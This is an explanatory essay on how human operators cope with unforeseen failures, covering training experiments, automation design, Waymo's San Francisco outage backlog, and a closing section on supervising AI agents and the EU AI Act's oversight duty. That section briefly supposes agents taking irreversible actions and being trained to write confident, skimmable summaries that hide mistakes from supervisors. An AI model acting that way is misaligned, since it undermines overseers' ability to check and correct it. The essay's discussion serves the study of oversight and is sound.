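In the final test, the pilots took off from an unfamiliar airport with a shorter runway. The right engine gradually lost most of its thrust, the left one faltered for three seconds, and then the rudder lost 80 percent of its effect. The pilots had practised an engine failure and a rudder failure separately, but never together, and had never had to work out how to land in this condition. They could keep their speed high, or descend steeply with little power. Reducing power on the good engine would also help.

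| Result of the final test | Varied practice | Repeated practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |
| Average throttle on the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last stage flown with a helpful difference in throttle | 46% | 18% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22.0 s | 20.5 s |
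| Average time to name the rudder failure | 10.9 s | 24.1 s |

The difference in landings is very large. With only ten pilots in each group, the true gap could be between about 27 and 86 percentage points, but even 27 points would matter. The differences in throttle use were also statistically significant.

The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to name the faults, and only 12 of the 20 pilots correctly named the rudder failure. Varied practice seems to have helped pilots mainly by teaching them how the aircraft would behave. Pilots who had it rated the events as easier to understand than the control group did (3.95 out of 5 versus 3.10). Three pilots in the control group responded to losing aileron control by adding power.

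The varied group had taken longer to identify the faults during practice, so an instructor who judged the two methods by how well practice went could easily have chosen the worse one.

The pilots took the test straight after practising, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Three pilots in the varied group had also lost aileron control during practice and may have learned from the fright, but the difference in landings remained significant when they were excluded. The experiment also can't show whether variety, mixing or surprise mattered most.

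Before the final test, the pilots faced a fault unrelated to thrust, in which the airspeed display fell steadily below the true speed. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the control group 136, a difference that was not significant. The researchers included this test to check that the groups were otherwise similar, and the result is consistent with that. But it also suggests that varied practice has limits. Half an hour of it greatly helped pilots with a new problem of the same kind but did not clearly help them with a different kind, though a test with nine usable times in each group could have missed a moderate benefit.

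### General rules, mistakes and attention

Some researchers have tried to teach skills that would help with any fault. Three of their experiments used the simulation of a spacecraft's air supply from the earlier comparison of procedure and system training. Participants had to diagnose faults while keeping the cabin's air within safe limits.

In *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*, Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues taught general rules of thumb to trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies. All 39 trainees had about four hours of training, mostly in procedures. For 25 minutes of it, 19 of them learned six rules, three about diagnosis and three about control. One rule was not to confuse one fault with another, and another was to act even in an unfamiliar situation. The other 20 trainees spent those 25 minutes hearing how the European space programme selects astronauts.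 Everyone took a 70-minute test a week later, and the 19 taught the rules had them on a card, posters and a large slide.

Error training relies on the idea that a mistake shows people where their mental model is wrong. The instructor gives them little guidance, lets them explore and tells them that mistakes are useful. In *The interaction of drill and practice and error training with individual differences*, Kluge, Ritzmann and colleagues compared this with drill among 38 apprentices at a German telecommunications company. The 18 apprentices in the drill group practised each of five faults five times by following the steps. The 20 in the error group practised each fault three times, guided by questions such as "What needs to be fixed?" rather than by steps. Both groups took a test nine weeks later.

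Emphasis-shift training teaches people to divide their attention. Trainees work with the whole system but concentrate on one part of the job at a time, in this case either finding the fault or keeping the air stable. In *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues gave this training to 13 technical students and drill to another 13. A third group of 14 had emphasis-shift training with pauses, in which the instructor froze the simulation and asked the students what was happening, what it meant and what to do next. The researchers tested all 40 students immediately after training and again two and six weeks later.

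The table shows the percentage of faults that participants diagnosed wrongly. The emphasis-shift training figures are averages over the three tests, and the error training figures are calculated from the regression that Kluge and colleagues report.

| Training | Practised faults: this training | Practised faults: comparison group | New faults: this training | New faults: comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
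| General rules | 30% | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Error training | 73% | 35% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Emphasis shift | 47% | 35% | 43% | 48% |
| Emphasis shift with pauses | 53% | 35% | 47% | 48% |

General rules improved diagnosis by about 0.7 standard deviations overall. But they helped at least as much with practised faults as with new ones, so they probably made the trainees more careful rather than better at dealing with novelty. The trainees with the rules also had 25 more minutes of relevant teaching than the others.

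On new faults, however, the trainees with the rules let the cabin's air go outside its limits 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.0 percent for the other group. When a fault also disabled the repair function and the most useful control panel, the figures were 21.6 and 16.3 percent. The trainees with the rules also reported more fatigue (54 compared with 37 on a 100-point scale). Sauer and colleagues suggest that the rules conflicted, because those about diagnosis encouraged reflection and those about control encouraged action. An operator who finds the right cause but lets the plant drift out of limits has not necessarily done better than one who gets the cause wrong but keeps the plant stable.

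The results for error training conflict with earlier research. Kluge and colleagues report that Keith and Frese (2008) combined many experiments and found an average benefit of 0.44 standard deviations. This means the average person with error training does better than about 67 percent of people without it. The benefit was larger when people got clear feedback and when the test required them to adapt what they had learned.

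Kluge and colleagues think the type of task explains the conflict. Many earlier experiments taught people to use software such as word processors, which stops and waits when the user makes a mistake. The air-supply simulation keeps running, so mistakes build up and their effects are hard to trace. A power station is more like the simulation. Operators there can learn from mistakes only if somebody helps them see which action caused which effect. The groups also came from training centres in different cities, so they may have differed in other ways.

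Burkolter and colleagues conclude that emphasis-shift training with pauses helped people diagnose new faults, but the averages give little support for this. The group trained this way got 47 percent of its diagnoses of new faults wrong, compared with 48 percent for the drill group. Its results on new faults look relatively good mainly because it did badly on practised ones. After six weeks, it got 36 percent wrong on new faults, compared with 46 percent for the drill group, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance.

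Drill was clearly better than error training for practised faults, and probably better than emphasis-shift training too. Real operators will meet many of those faults again, so a plant that replaced drill with either method would risk giving up a known benefit for an uncertain one. However, all these participants were beginners. Experienced operators already use many general rules without thinking, so they might gain less from learning them or find them less tiring to use.

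### A routine for the first moments

People have to get over their surprise before they can reason about a fault. Some trainers therefore teach operators a short routine for calming down and looking at everything before they settle on an explanation.

Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested a routine with the initials COOL:

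- **Calm down:** breathe deeply, sit upright, and relax the shoulders and hands.
- **Observe:** call out the basic readings, such as speed and altitude, and what the aircraft is doing.
- **Outline:** say what might be wrong, or at least describe how the aircraft is behaving.
- **Lead:** make a plan and carry it out.

Twelve airline pilots learned the routine and practised it on a set of faults, while another twelve practised the same faults without it. The researchers told the first group that flying the aircraft always took priority. Each pilot then flew alone through four surprises in a simulated light aircraft. One wing flap failed to extend, cargo slid towards the tail, a bird strike set off a false stall warning, and the airspeed display went wrong.

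The researchers scored the pilots on whether they took specific sensible actions:

| Part of the response | Standards met with the routine | Standards met without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The routine helped pilots make better plans but made their first reactions worse. The differences in control and decisions were statistically significant. When the flap failed, all 12 pilots without the routine kept the aircraft from rolling past 40 degrees, but only 8 of the 12 with it did. When the cargo moved, the nose rose sharply and the aircraft could stall within seconds. Recordings survived for eight pilots with the routine who let the nose rise too far, and five of them began calling out readings before they had recovered. The experiment may have exaggerated this problem, because the pilots knew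 the researchers wanted to see the routine.

None of the 24 pilots worked out that cargo had moved. Some still made good decisions, such as climbing higher before changing the flap setting, because they noticed that the nose was hard to hold down. These pilots could protect themselves without a diagnosis, much as nuclear crews can when they follow symptom-based procedures.

A larger project at the Dutch airline KLM, which EASA commissioned from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), produced encouraging but weaker evidence. *Startle Effect Management* describes how 44 pilots learned a similar routine in a 90-minute class and an hour of simulator coaching. They practised sitting back, breathing deeply, checking on their colleague and calling out what they saw before interpreting it.

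Before the training, 8 of 19 pilots (42 percent) called out their observations first. Of all 44 pilots, 66 percent did so after the class and 89 percent after the simulator coaching. But the tests used different emergencies and there was no untrained control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or easier scenarios. The instructors were also scoring habits they had just taught. Their scores show that pilots can learn the routine in an afternoon, but not that it leads to better decisions.

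Together, the two projects suggest teaching such a routine with a clear starting point. Landman and colleagues propose adding a first step such as "Fly". In a control room, the equivalent would be to carry out the immediate safety actions and check that the plant is stable before anyone pauses to think. Trainees would have to practise choosing when to pause, since just telling the pilots to put flying first did not work reliably.

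### Connecting procedures to the system

An operator can know both the procedures and how the system works without connecting them. For instance, they may know that step 6 shuts a valve and that the valve feeds a cooler, but not think of step 6 when the cooler is the problem.

In *Training for Generalization*, Billman, Catrambone and colleagues tried to teach these connections in an exploratory NASA study with 27 aerospace engineering students. The students learned to run simulated International Space Station equipment that removed carbon dioxide, supplied cooling water and distributed power. One group of 14 studied the facts and procedures separately. The other 13 learned the same material in an integrated course that mixed the topics and grouped the steps of each procedure by purpose. They also had to make predictions, find the part of a diagram that a given step affected, and find the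 step that changed a given part.

The researchers kept troubleshooting out of the training so that it would be new in the tests. The two groups did about equally well on a familiar task and on two tasks in which a procedure would fail unless the students first changed something else. But significantly more students from the integrated course succeeded when they had to combine parts of different procedures.

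In the most unusual test, the students had to write a new procedure for checking a valve, although nobody had taught them to write procedures or test equipment. The basic steps were worth 16 points, and good additions earned extra points. The median score was 15 for the integrated group and 5 for the other. Five students, all in the integrated group, added steps to monitor the system.

The difference is big, but the evidence for it is weak. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and Billman and colleagues were still developing their tests and looking for patterns in many measures. They describe their statistics as a way of choosing which differences to take seriously. The students were also engineers, who may find it easier than most operators to learn from diagrams. Even so, writing a procedure is close to what an operator has to do when none exists, and few other experiments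 have tested people on a task so different from their training.

### How new were the new faults?

Most of these tests required people to use practised principles in new combinations. The pilots with a weak engine and a weak rudder had practised with each problem. The "new" faults in the air-supply simulation were mostly blocked valves, leaks and failed controls, like the old ones but in different places. Such tests are fair for emergencies like the one at Davis-Besse, in which mostly ordinary faults combined.

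An epistemic failure can be further from the training than this, because it may contradict what the trainers believe. Before the upset on Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, a very good course on the Boeing 777 would have taught pilots that the aircraft's spare sensors and software prevented unreliable airspeed. Pilots who learned this well might have taken longer to suspect the readings. None of the experiments described here taught people something false and then tested whether they could stop believing it.

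Researchers could test this kind of training fairly easily. They could teach two groups the same convincing but incomplete account of a simulated plant, and give only one group practice at finding evidence against such accounts. Then they could give both groups a failure that the account ruled out. They would also need to include false alarms, because an operator who distrusts every reading is dangerous too.

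### Evidence-based training at airlines

Airlines can use some of these ideas in their regular simulator sessions. In evidence-based training, they assess pilots on general competencies, such as solving problems and managing workload, and choose scenarios that develop those competencies. Traditional checks rely more on a fixed list of manoeuvres, which pilots can learn to expect. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, published a manual on evidence-based training in 2013.

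By 2018, European rules covered startle and surprise in evidence-based training, crew cooperation training and training on recovering from a loss of control. But NLR noted that trainers had limited knowledge of how to teach pilots to handle these effects. Training that assesses general competencies can also still be predictable, because if every crew in an airline gets the same scenario, later crews will probably hear about it from earlier ones. An airline would have to vary the details and keep them secret to get the kind of practice that helped the pilots in the engine-failure experiment.

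### A year's training for one control-room crew

The following plan illustrates how an invented crew of five at a power station might divide 60 hours of training a year, in addition to any practice they get at work. No study has tested this mix, and the hours given to each part are a judgement.

| Part of the plan | Hours a year | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Core procedures | 24 | 2 hours a month |
| Varied, unannounced faults | 18 | 1.5 hours a month |
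| Reasoning aloud from diagrams | 12 | 1 hour a month |
| Tests on faults the crew has never been taught | 6 | 1.5 hours every three months |

Core procedures get the most training time because the crew is most likely to need them and drill works well for faults the crew has practised. The crew rehearses shutdown, the response to loss of cooling, and regular checks of safety functions until every member can do them reliably. New operators would spend more of the year on these procedures.

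Monthly sessions are a precaution against forgetting. In the experiment by Burkolter and colleagues, the students kept the air within limits less well after six weeks than after two. On new faults, it was out of limits 4 to 7 percent of the time at two weeks and 15 to 18 percent at six. The new faults were different each time, so the later ones may have been harder. A working crew would also forget less than students who did not use the system between tests.

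If each varied fault took half an hour, including discussion, the crew would face 36 in a year. The instructor chooses a few principles and varies everything else. In January, for example, the water level in a steam generator might fall because a pump trips at full power. In March it might fall because a valve sticks during start-up, and in June the level might be normal but the display wrong. Some sessions contain no fault, so the crew also has to recognise when nothing is wrong. The crew first stabilises the plant, then pauses to call out readings and compare explanations.

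During the hour of reasoning aloud, the crew works from a diagram of pipes and power supplies. The instructor points to a valve and asks what would happen if it closed. One operator predicts which readings would change, in what order and why, and another looks for a different fault that would produce the same readings. They then close the valve in the simulator, so they can correct a wrong prediction at once. They also match each step of a procedure to the part of the diagram it affects, as the NASA students did.

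Every three months, the crew faces a fault it has never been taught. An engineer from outside the training department chooses the fault, because instructors might unintentionally prepare the crew for it. Two of the year's four faults combine familiar principles in a new way. The other two contradict something in the training material, such as a statement that two sensors can't fail together. The fault runs for 45 minutes, and the crew discusses it for another 45.

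The instructor records how long the plant was outside its limits, whether the crew protected the safety functions, how soon it gave up a wrong explanation and how many routine checks it missed. After each test, the fault becomes one of the varied exercises, and the engineer has to find a new fault.

A crew can learn what it needs to work on from four tests a year, but those tests are too few to establish whether the plan is better than the old training. Suppose crews successfully handle 50 percent of the test faults under the old training and 70 percent under the new plan. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 186 tests, 93 under each kind of training. A station with six crews, three on each kind, would take nearly eight years to complete them. In practice it would take longer, because repeated tests of the same crew are not independent.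 Several stations would have to use the same tests and pool their results.

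## How should the operator's role be designed?

Training can prepare an operator only for a job that a person can do. Designers determine much of that job when they choose what to automate, what to display and how many systems to assign to each operator.

### Can a person be the backup?

Bainbridge starts with two facts about a system: how fast a failure develops, and whether operators can shut the system down simply and cheaply. They lead to four choices:

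| Situation | Choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | Automatic shutdown | False alarms stop production |
| Shutdown is costly or dangerous, and harm follows within seconds | Automatic stabilisation | Engineers have to make it reliable, whatever the expense |
| Shutdown is costly or dangerous, and there is a little more time, but not enough to find the cause | A practised manual response to gain time | Frequent practice on a realistic simulator |
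| Operators can leave the process alone for several minutes | Human diagnosis, then action by hand | Operators need skill and up-to-date information |

Bainbridge argues that engineers should not build a process if it can fail in ways that cause unacceptable harm within seconds and they can't make the automatic response reliable. When there is slightly more time, but not enough for a person to perform every action needed, she says the automation should perform some of the actions and a highly practised operator the rest.

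A person can be the backup only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until serious harm

In Beringer and Harris's runaway trim test, pilots took about 45 seconds on average to notice the problem and stop the movement. If the aircraft had become unrecoverable after 30 seconds, the average pilot in that study would have been too late.

The final collapse of the Iberian grid took 24 seconds, so only an automatic response could have stopped it. At Davis-Besse, the reactor shut down automatically, but the crew still had to restore its cooling. Engineers who consider a shutdown an easy option have to account for the work that remains afterwards.

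Designers can often calculate how fast the effects of an unforeseen failure will develop, even though they can't know how it will start. For example, a steam generator that has lost its water supply will boil dry in roughly the same time whatever stopped the water.

### Leaving some problems to operators

One way to keep operators able to diagnose faults is to automate less than engineers could. JW Mason suggested this in a comment on Macroresilience, reasoning that if full automation is impossible, people who routinely solve small problems will be better prepared for the rare critical ones. Parameswaran agreed. Bainbridge had already proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She wrote that where this suggestion is "laughable", the company must provide simulator practice instead.

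The cost is that people will make mistakes that the automation would have avoided. Suppose a plant leaves its operators 50 small disturbances a year and they mishandle 2 percent of them, which is one mistake a year. Suppose also that this practice cuts their chance of mishandling a hard take-over from 10 percent to 8, and that they face five hard take-overs a year. If every mishandled take-over causes an accident, the practice prevents

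5 × 0.02 = 0.1 accidents a year

If the yearly mistake on a small disturbance also caused an accident, the policy would cause ten times as many accidents as it prevented. If a safety system caught 99 of every 100 such mistakes, the policy would cause 0.01 accidents a year and prevent 0.1. So operators should practise on the real plant where other barriers usually stop their mistakes from causing accidents. The improvement from 10 percent to 8 is a guess, and the case for partial automation depends heavily on it.

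Designers also have to choose which work to leave to the operator. Casner's pilots missed far more speed targets when they shared the flying with automatic thrust than when they did everything themselves, which is a reason to automate whole tasks rather than parts of them. The choice also depends on workload. Bainbridge cites a 1981 study by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In an earlier study, Ephrath found that computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

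This suggests giving operators more to do in quiet periods and more help in busy ones. Left to themselves, operators may do the reverse. Sinaiko reported in 1972 that people let the computer do most of the work when the workload was light, and overrode it much more often when the workload was heavy. A computer can instead take over automatically once tasks start to queue, as in a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse. Bainbridge adds that operators must then know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise they have the same problem as a human team in which nobody knows who is responsible for what.

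*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that researchers at RTE, the French grid company, designed to keep human operators in practice. RTE's operators mostly look for solutions by hand and check them in a simulation. The assistant would point out the tasks that matter and recommend actions, while the operators stayed in charge and kept solving some problems manually. The paper describes a plan, so it can't show whether operators would keep their skills. It also raises the concern that persuasive recommendations could make operators dependent on the system. Bainbridge similarly objected that a person who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being "intelligent".

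### Failures that operators can see

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". People are good at working at a reduced level when something goes wrong, but a computer that does this makes its failure harder to notice. She therefore recommends that automatic controls also monitor for unusual changes in what they control.

For example, a controller might normally keep a tank full by holding a valve 40 percent open. As a pump wears out, the controller opens the valve to 50 percent, then 70, then 100. The tank stays full until the valve can't open any further, and then the level falls. An alert at 60 percent could give the operators days to find the worn pump.

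*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025), a talk on how people and software work together, summarises Rayo and colleagues' study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that some automated systems hid the faults of others. Some compensated for a fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from, and control could then pass to the crew late and abruptly. All 18 flights had gone wrong in some way, so the study can show how automation hides faults but not how often it does so without causing trouble.

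Parameswaran goes further, proposing as a rule of thumb that engineers should not use redundancy to protect a system from non-critical errors, because people then learn nothing until a catastrophe. Another commenter, Bryan Willman, objected that many systems correct huge numbers of errors automatically. A laptop's hard disk may correct many every second, and nobody could read a report on each one.

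Willman's objection is convincing when applied to an alarm for every error, but less convincing when applied to a record of errors. A plant that makes 480 small corrections a day would set off an alarm every three minutes. A weekly list of the ten corrections that have grown most would take a few minutes to read. Engineers can keep the barrier and still show people how often it has worked. On Malaysia Airlines Flight 124's aircraft, mechanics would have learned more from a count of failed parts than they did from the single unchanging fault message.

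A clear warning of failure also isn't enough if it comes only at the last moment. The autopilot on Air France Flight 447 gave one when it disconnected, and the crew were still surprised.

### Displays that show what should balance

An operator can notice an unforeseen fault more easily if the display shows how the readings should relate to each other. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed this idea, called ecological interface design, in the early 1990s. A conventional display shows each reading separately and adds alarms for the faults that designers thought of. An ecological display also shows the physical constraints on the process, such as that water flowing into a tank must either stay there or flow out.

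In the earlier example of the leaking tank, an ecological display would show the change in volume expected from the flow meters (zero) beside the measured change (a loss of 100 litres a minute), so the operator would see the mismatch at once. The designer does not need a list of possible faults, because a leak, an unmetered pipe and a broken level gauge all produce the same mismatch. The operator still has to work out which of them caused it.

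In a study published in *Human Factors* in 2008, Catherine Burns and colleagues had licensed nuclear operators use ecological displays, traditional displays and a more modern conventional design in a full-scale simulator. When no procedure covered the event, the ecological displays improved the operators' awareness of the situation, mainly while they were detecting the problem. When there was a procedure, the ecological displays had no clear advantage. This is encouraging because unforeseen failures have no procedures, but operators need more than awareness of a fault to handle it.

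Such displays need extra sensors and a good model of the plant, and designers can build a false belief about the plant into a display as easily as into a procedure. Bainbridge notes that operators used to computer-generated displays may struggle if the displays fail in an emergency, so she considers it sensible to wire the most important readings directly to their instruments. She also wonders how much operators will learn about a process if the display is so clear that they never have to think. Designers could test this by training one group on the clear display and another on a plain one, then giving both groups the plain one.

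### Limits that operators can and can't override

Designers can also restrict what operators do, either with hard limits, like Airbus's, or with limits that pilots can exceed, like Boeing's. In a reply that Macroresilience quotes, Airbus argued that its limits give aircraft of very different sizes the same "feel", which builds pilots' proficiency and confidence. A hard limit also simplifies some emergencies. A pilot who has to climb steeply to avoid a mountain can pull the stick fully back without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall.

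But a computer that enforces a limit depends on its sensors. On the Qantas A330 in 2008, false air data led the flight computers to push the nose down although the aircraft was flying normally. The study Woods summarises also found that automation can counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to resolve a deteriorating situation. Hard limits can also disappear when pilots most need them, as on Flight 447, where the computers stopped preventing a stall once they had lost reliable airspeed data.

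Limits that pilots can override avoid some of these problems but rely on pilots to judge correctly under stress. The override also has to work in the conditions that make it necessary. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the 737 MAX's electric trim, then found they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand at the speed they were flying.

Accident rates don't show which approach is safer, because the fly-by-wire airliners that have very few loss-of-control accidents include both Airbuses, which have hard limits, and the Boeing 787, whose limits pilots can exceed. Hard limits make most sense where operators are more likely to be wrong than the sensors are. An epistemic failure can make the sensors more likely to be wrong, so designers of a hard limit should at least give the computer an independent source of data to check the sensors against, as Boeing did with the 777's flight computer.

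### One operator for many systems

A company can give operators more practice without making its machines less reliable if it gives each operator more of them. Suppose a unit has one fault every 10,000 hours and an operator works 1,600 hours a year:

1 unit: 1,600 / 10,000 = 0.16 faults a year, or one about every six years

50 units: 50 × 0.16 = 8 faults a year

An operator who handles eight faults a year will remember far more than one who handles a single fault every six years. But each unit has to alert the operator, which it can do only if it detects that something is wrong. Woods recalls the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which do the right thing for the world as they model it, even when the real world is different. Such a machine doesn't detect the mismatch, so nothing prompts it to alert the operator.

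The arrangement also depends on faults being independent. In this example, a fault occurs somewhere in the group every 200 hours. If each takes half an hour to deal with, the chance that another will start in the meantime is about

0.5 / 200 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400

If a shared design error stops all 50 units at once, the operator needs 25 hours to deal with them, and the last unit waits more than 24 hours. Staffing that is more than adequate for random failures can therefore be far too low for epistemic ones.

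### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off electricity to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the area. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant, who advises the car without driving it. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some then waited in streets that were already congested.

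The city described the consequences to a state regulator in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), using some figures that Waymo had disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the outage area, and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car eventually drove on in 96 percent of cases, which leaves up to 64 cars that someone had to retrieve. One stalled car was in the way of an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

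Being able to stop may not be enough for a driverless car to pass Bainbridge's test, because although one stopped car is a nuisance, hundreds can block a city's streets. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith repeats his long-held view that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state when an automated car can't continue. He distinguishes a car that simply pauses from one that, while waiting for help, keeps moving safely or reaches such a state. Shutting down the whole service also took time. Waymo suspended it at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8.

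Each remote assistant covers many cars. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly 43 cars each. A hypothetical example shows how suddenly this arrangement can fail. Suppose an assistant needs two minutes for each request and can answer 30 an hour. If each of the 43 cars sends one request every two hours, about 22 arrive every hour and the assistant keeps up. If each car sends one every hour, the queue grows by 13 an hour. After three hours, 39 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 78 minutes.

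Waymo gave San Francisco officials little help in checking whether it had enough staff. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or say when the company would increase its capacity, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

It is less clear whether this was an epistemic failure. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. So the company had some evidence that its assistants could keep up, but they could not do so for a large fleet in a large outage. However, a citywide power cut was foreseeable in a place that plans for earthquakes. There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025, when the city's dispatchers had to call the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. Philip Koopman, an expert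 on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure".

It is also uncertain how many of the stops the backlog caused. Waymo noted in its filing that it is not always possible to tell whether a stopped car needed remote help, and ordinary gridlock must have held up some of them. The power cut is good evidence that a single event can overwhelm operators who share a fleet, but weaker evidence about hidden design errors.

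Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but not necessarily in other unusual situations. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the company's cars again made a traffic jam worse on 4 July 2026. In November, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways after its cars had trouble at construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). When a fleet shares one design, regulators may have to restrict every car at once.

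Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup staff who wait for a catastrophe would have the same problem as any other operator who rarely intervenes. A company could avoid this by training people who do other jobs and giving them regular shifts as assistants. San Francisco's agencies want companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to rehearse them with the city when it asks.

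### Overseeing AI agents

Supervising an AI agent is similar to other operators' work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Stopping an agent is usually easy, but that does not undo what it has already done, which may include deleting files, sending money or publishing private data.

Bainbridge's test therefore works better for single actions than for a whole agent. If people can easily reverse an action, the agent can finish a piece of work and let its supervisor review everything together, but it should wait for approval before doing anything they can't easily reverse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both kinds of review, along with limits on what an agent may do without permission and automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement.

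Asking for fewer approvals leaves more time for each. If an agent requests 240 approvals a day and its supervisor spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes two hours. If only 8 are for irreversible actions, the supervisor could review only those, spend 10 minutes on each, and still save 40 minutes. But somebody has to sort the actions correctly beforehand, and an epistemic failure may involve an action that looked harmless.

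Mitchell and colleagues also want supervisors to keep their skills. They suggest that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, rotate between tasks and write down their own view before they see the agent's. Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the supervisor catches them. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to increase a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling supervisors about the planted errors might avoid this, but a few errors reveal little about one person. Suppose a company plants five a month. A good supervisor who catches 90 percent of errors will still miss at least one in about 41 percent of months:

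1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

A company that ordered retraining after every miss would often retrain the wrong people. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring supervisors is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge supervisors' performance. Their paper draws on research into other kinds of automation and does not test the full set of measures on people who supervise agents.

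Operators may need more than better explanations from the agent. Woods reports a study in which AI assistance helped people with some problems and hurt their performance on others, and the AI's explanations did not improve how well the person and the AI did together. He would rather show supervisors what each agent will do next, so they can prepare. He also wants teams to add capacity as they approach overload. As Waymo's backlog shows, requests pile up quickly once they arrive faster than people can answer them.

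Unlike with aircraft, developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems or judge how well they work. Mitchell and colleagues worry that if tired supervisors approve whatever reads well, developers may end up training agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make mistakes even harder to notice. This loop is a prediction, but developers could test it by comparing approvals with independent audits of the same work.

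### What a legal duty of oversight provides

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

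These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Many of the agents that people now supervise at work, such as coding assistants, may not count as high-risk.

The Act does most to ensure that overseers have the information they need, because it requires designers to make a system's output and limits understandable. It does less to ensure that they have enough time. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but sets no maximum number of decisions or systems per person. It also doesn't set how often overseers must practise working without the system, although a regulator could treat practice as part of competence. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise governance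 rules in general for containing little about whether people can realistically follow them.

Suppose a company asks one person to oversee 400 AI rankings of job applicants in an eight-hour day, which allows 72 seconds for each. If it takes six minutes to read an application properly, the overseer can check only 80 rankings, or 20 percent, despite having the authority to overturn all of them. The company would need five overseers to check every ranking. With only one, that person may become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for 320 rankings they had no time to check.

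Regulators could ask for evidence that the overseers' job is possible. Before using the system, a company would insert realistic errors without warning, at the normal workload, and measure how many its overseers caught in time to prevent harm. It would repeat the test every year, since overseers who passed might lose the skill.
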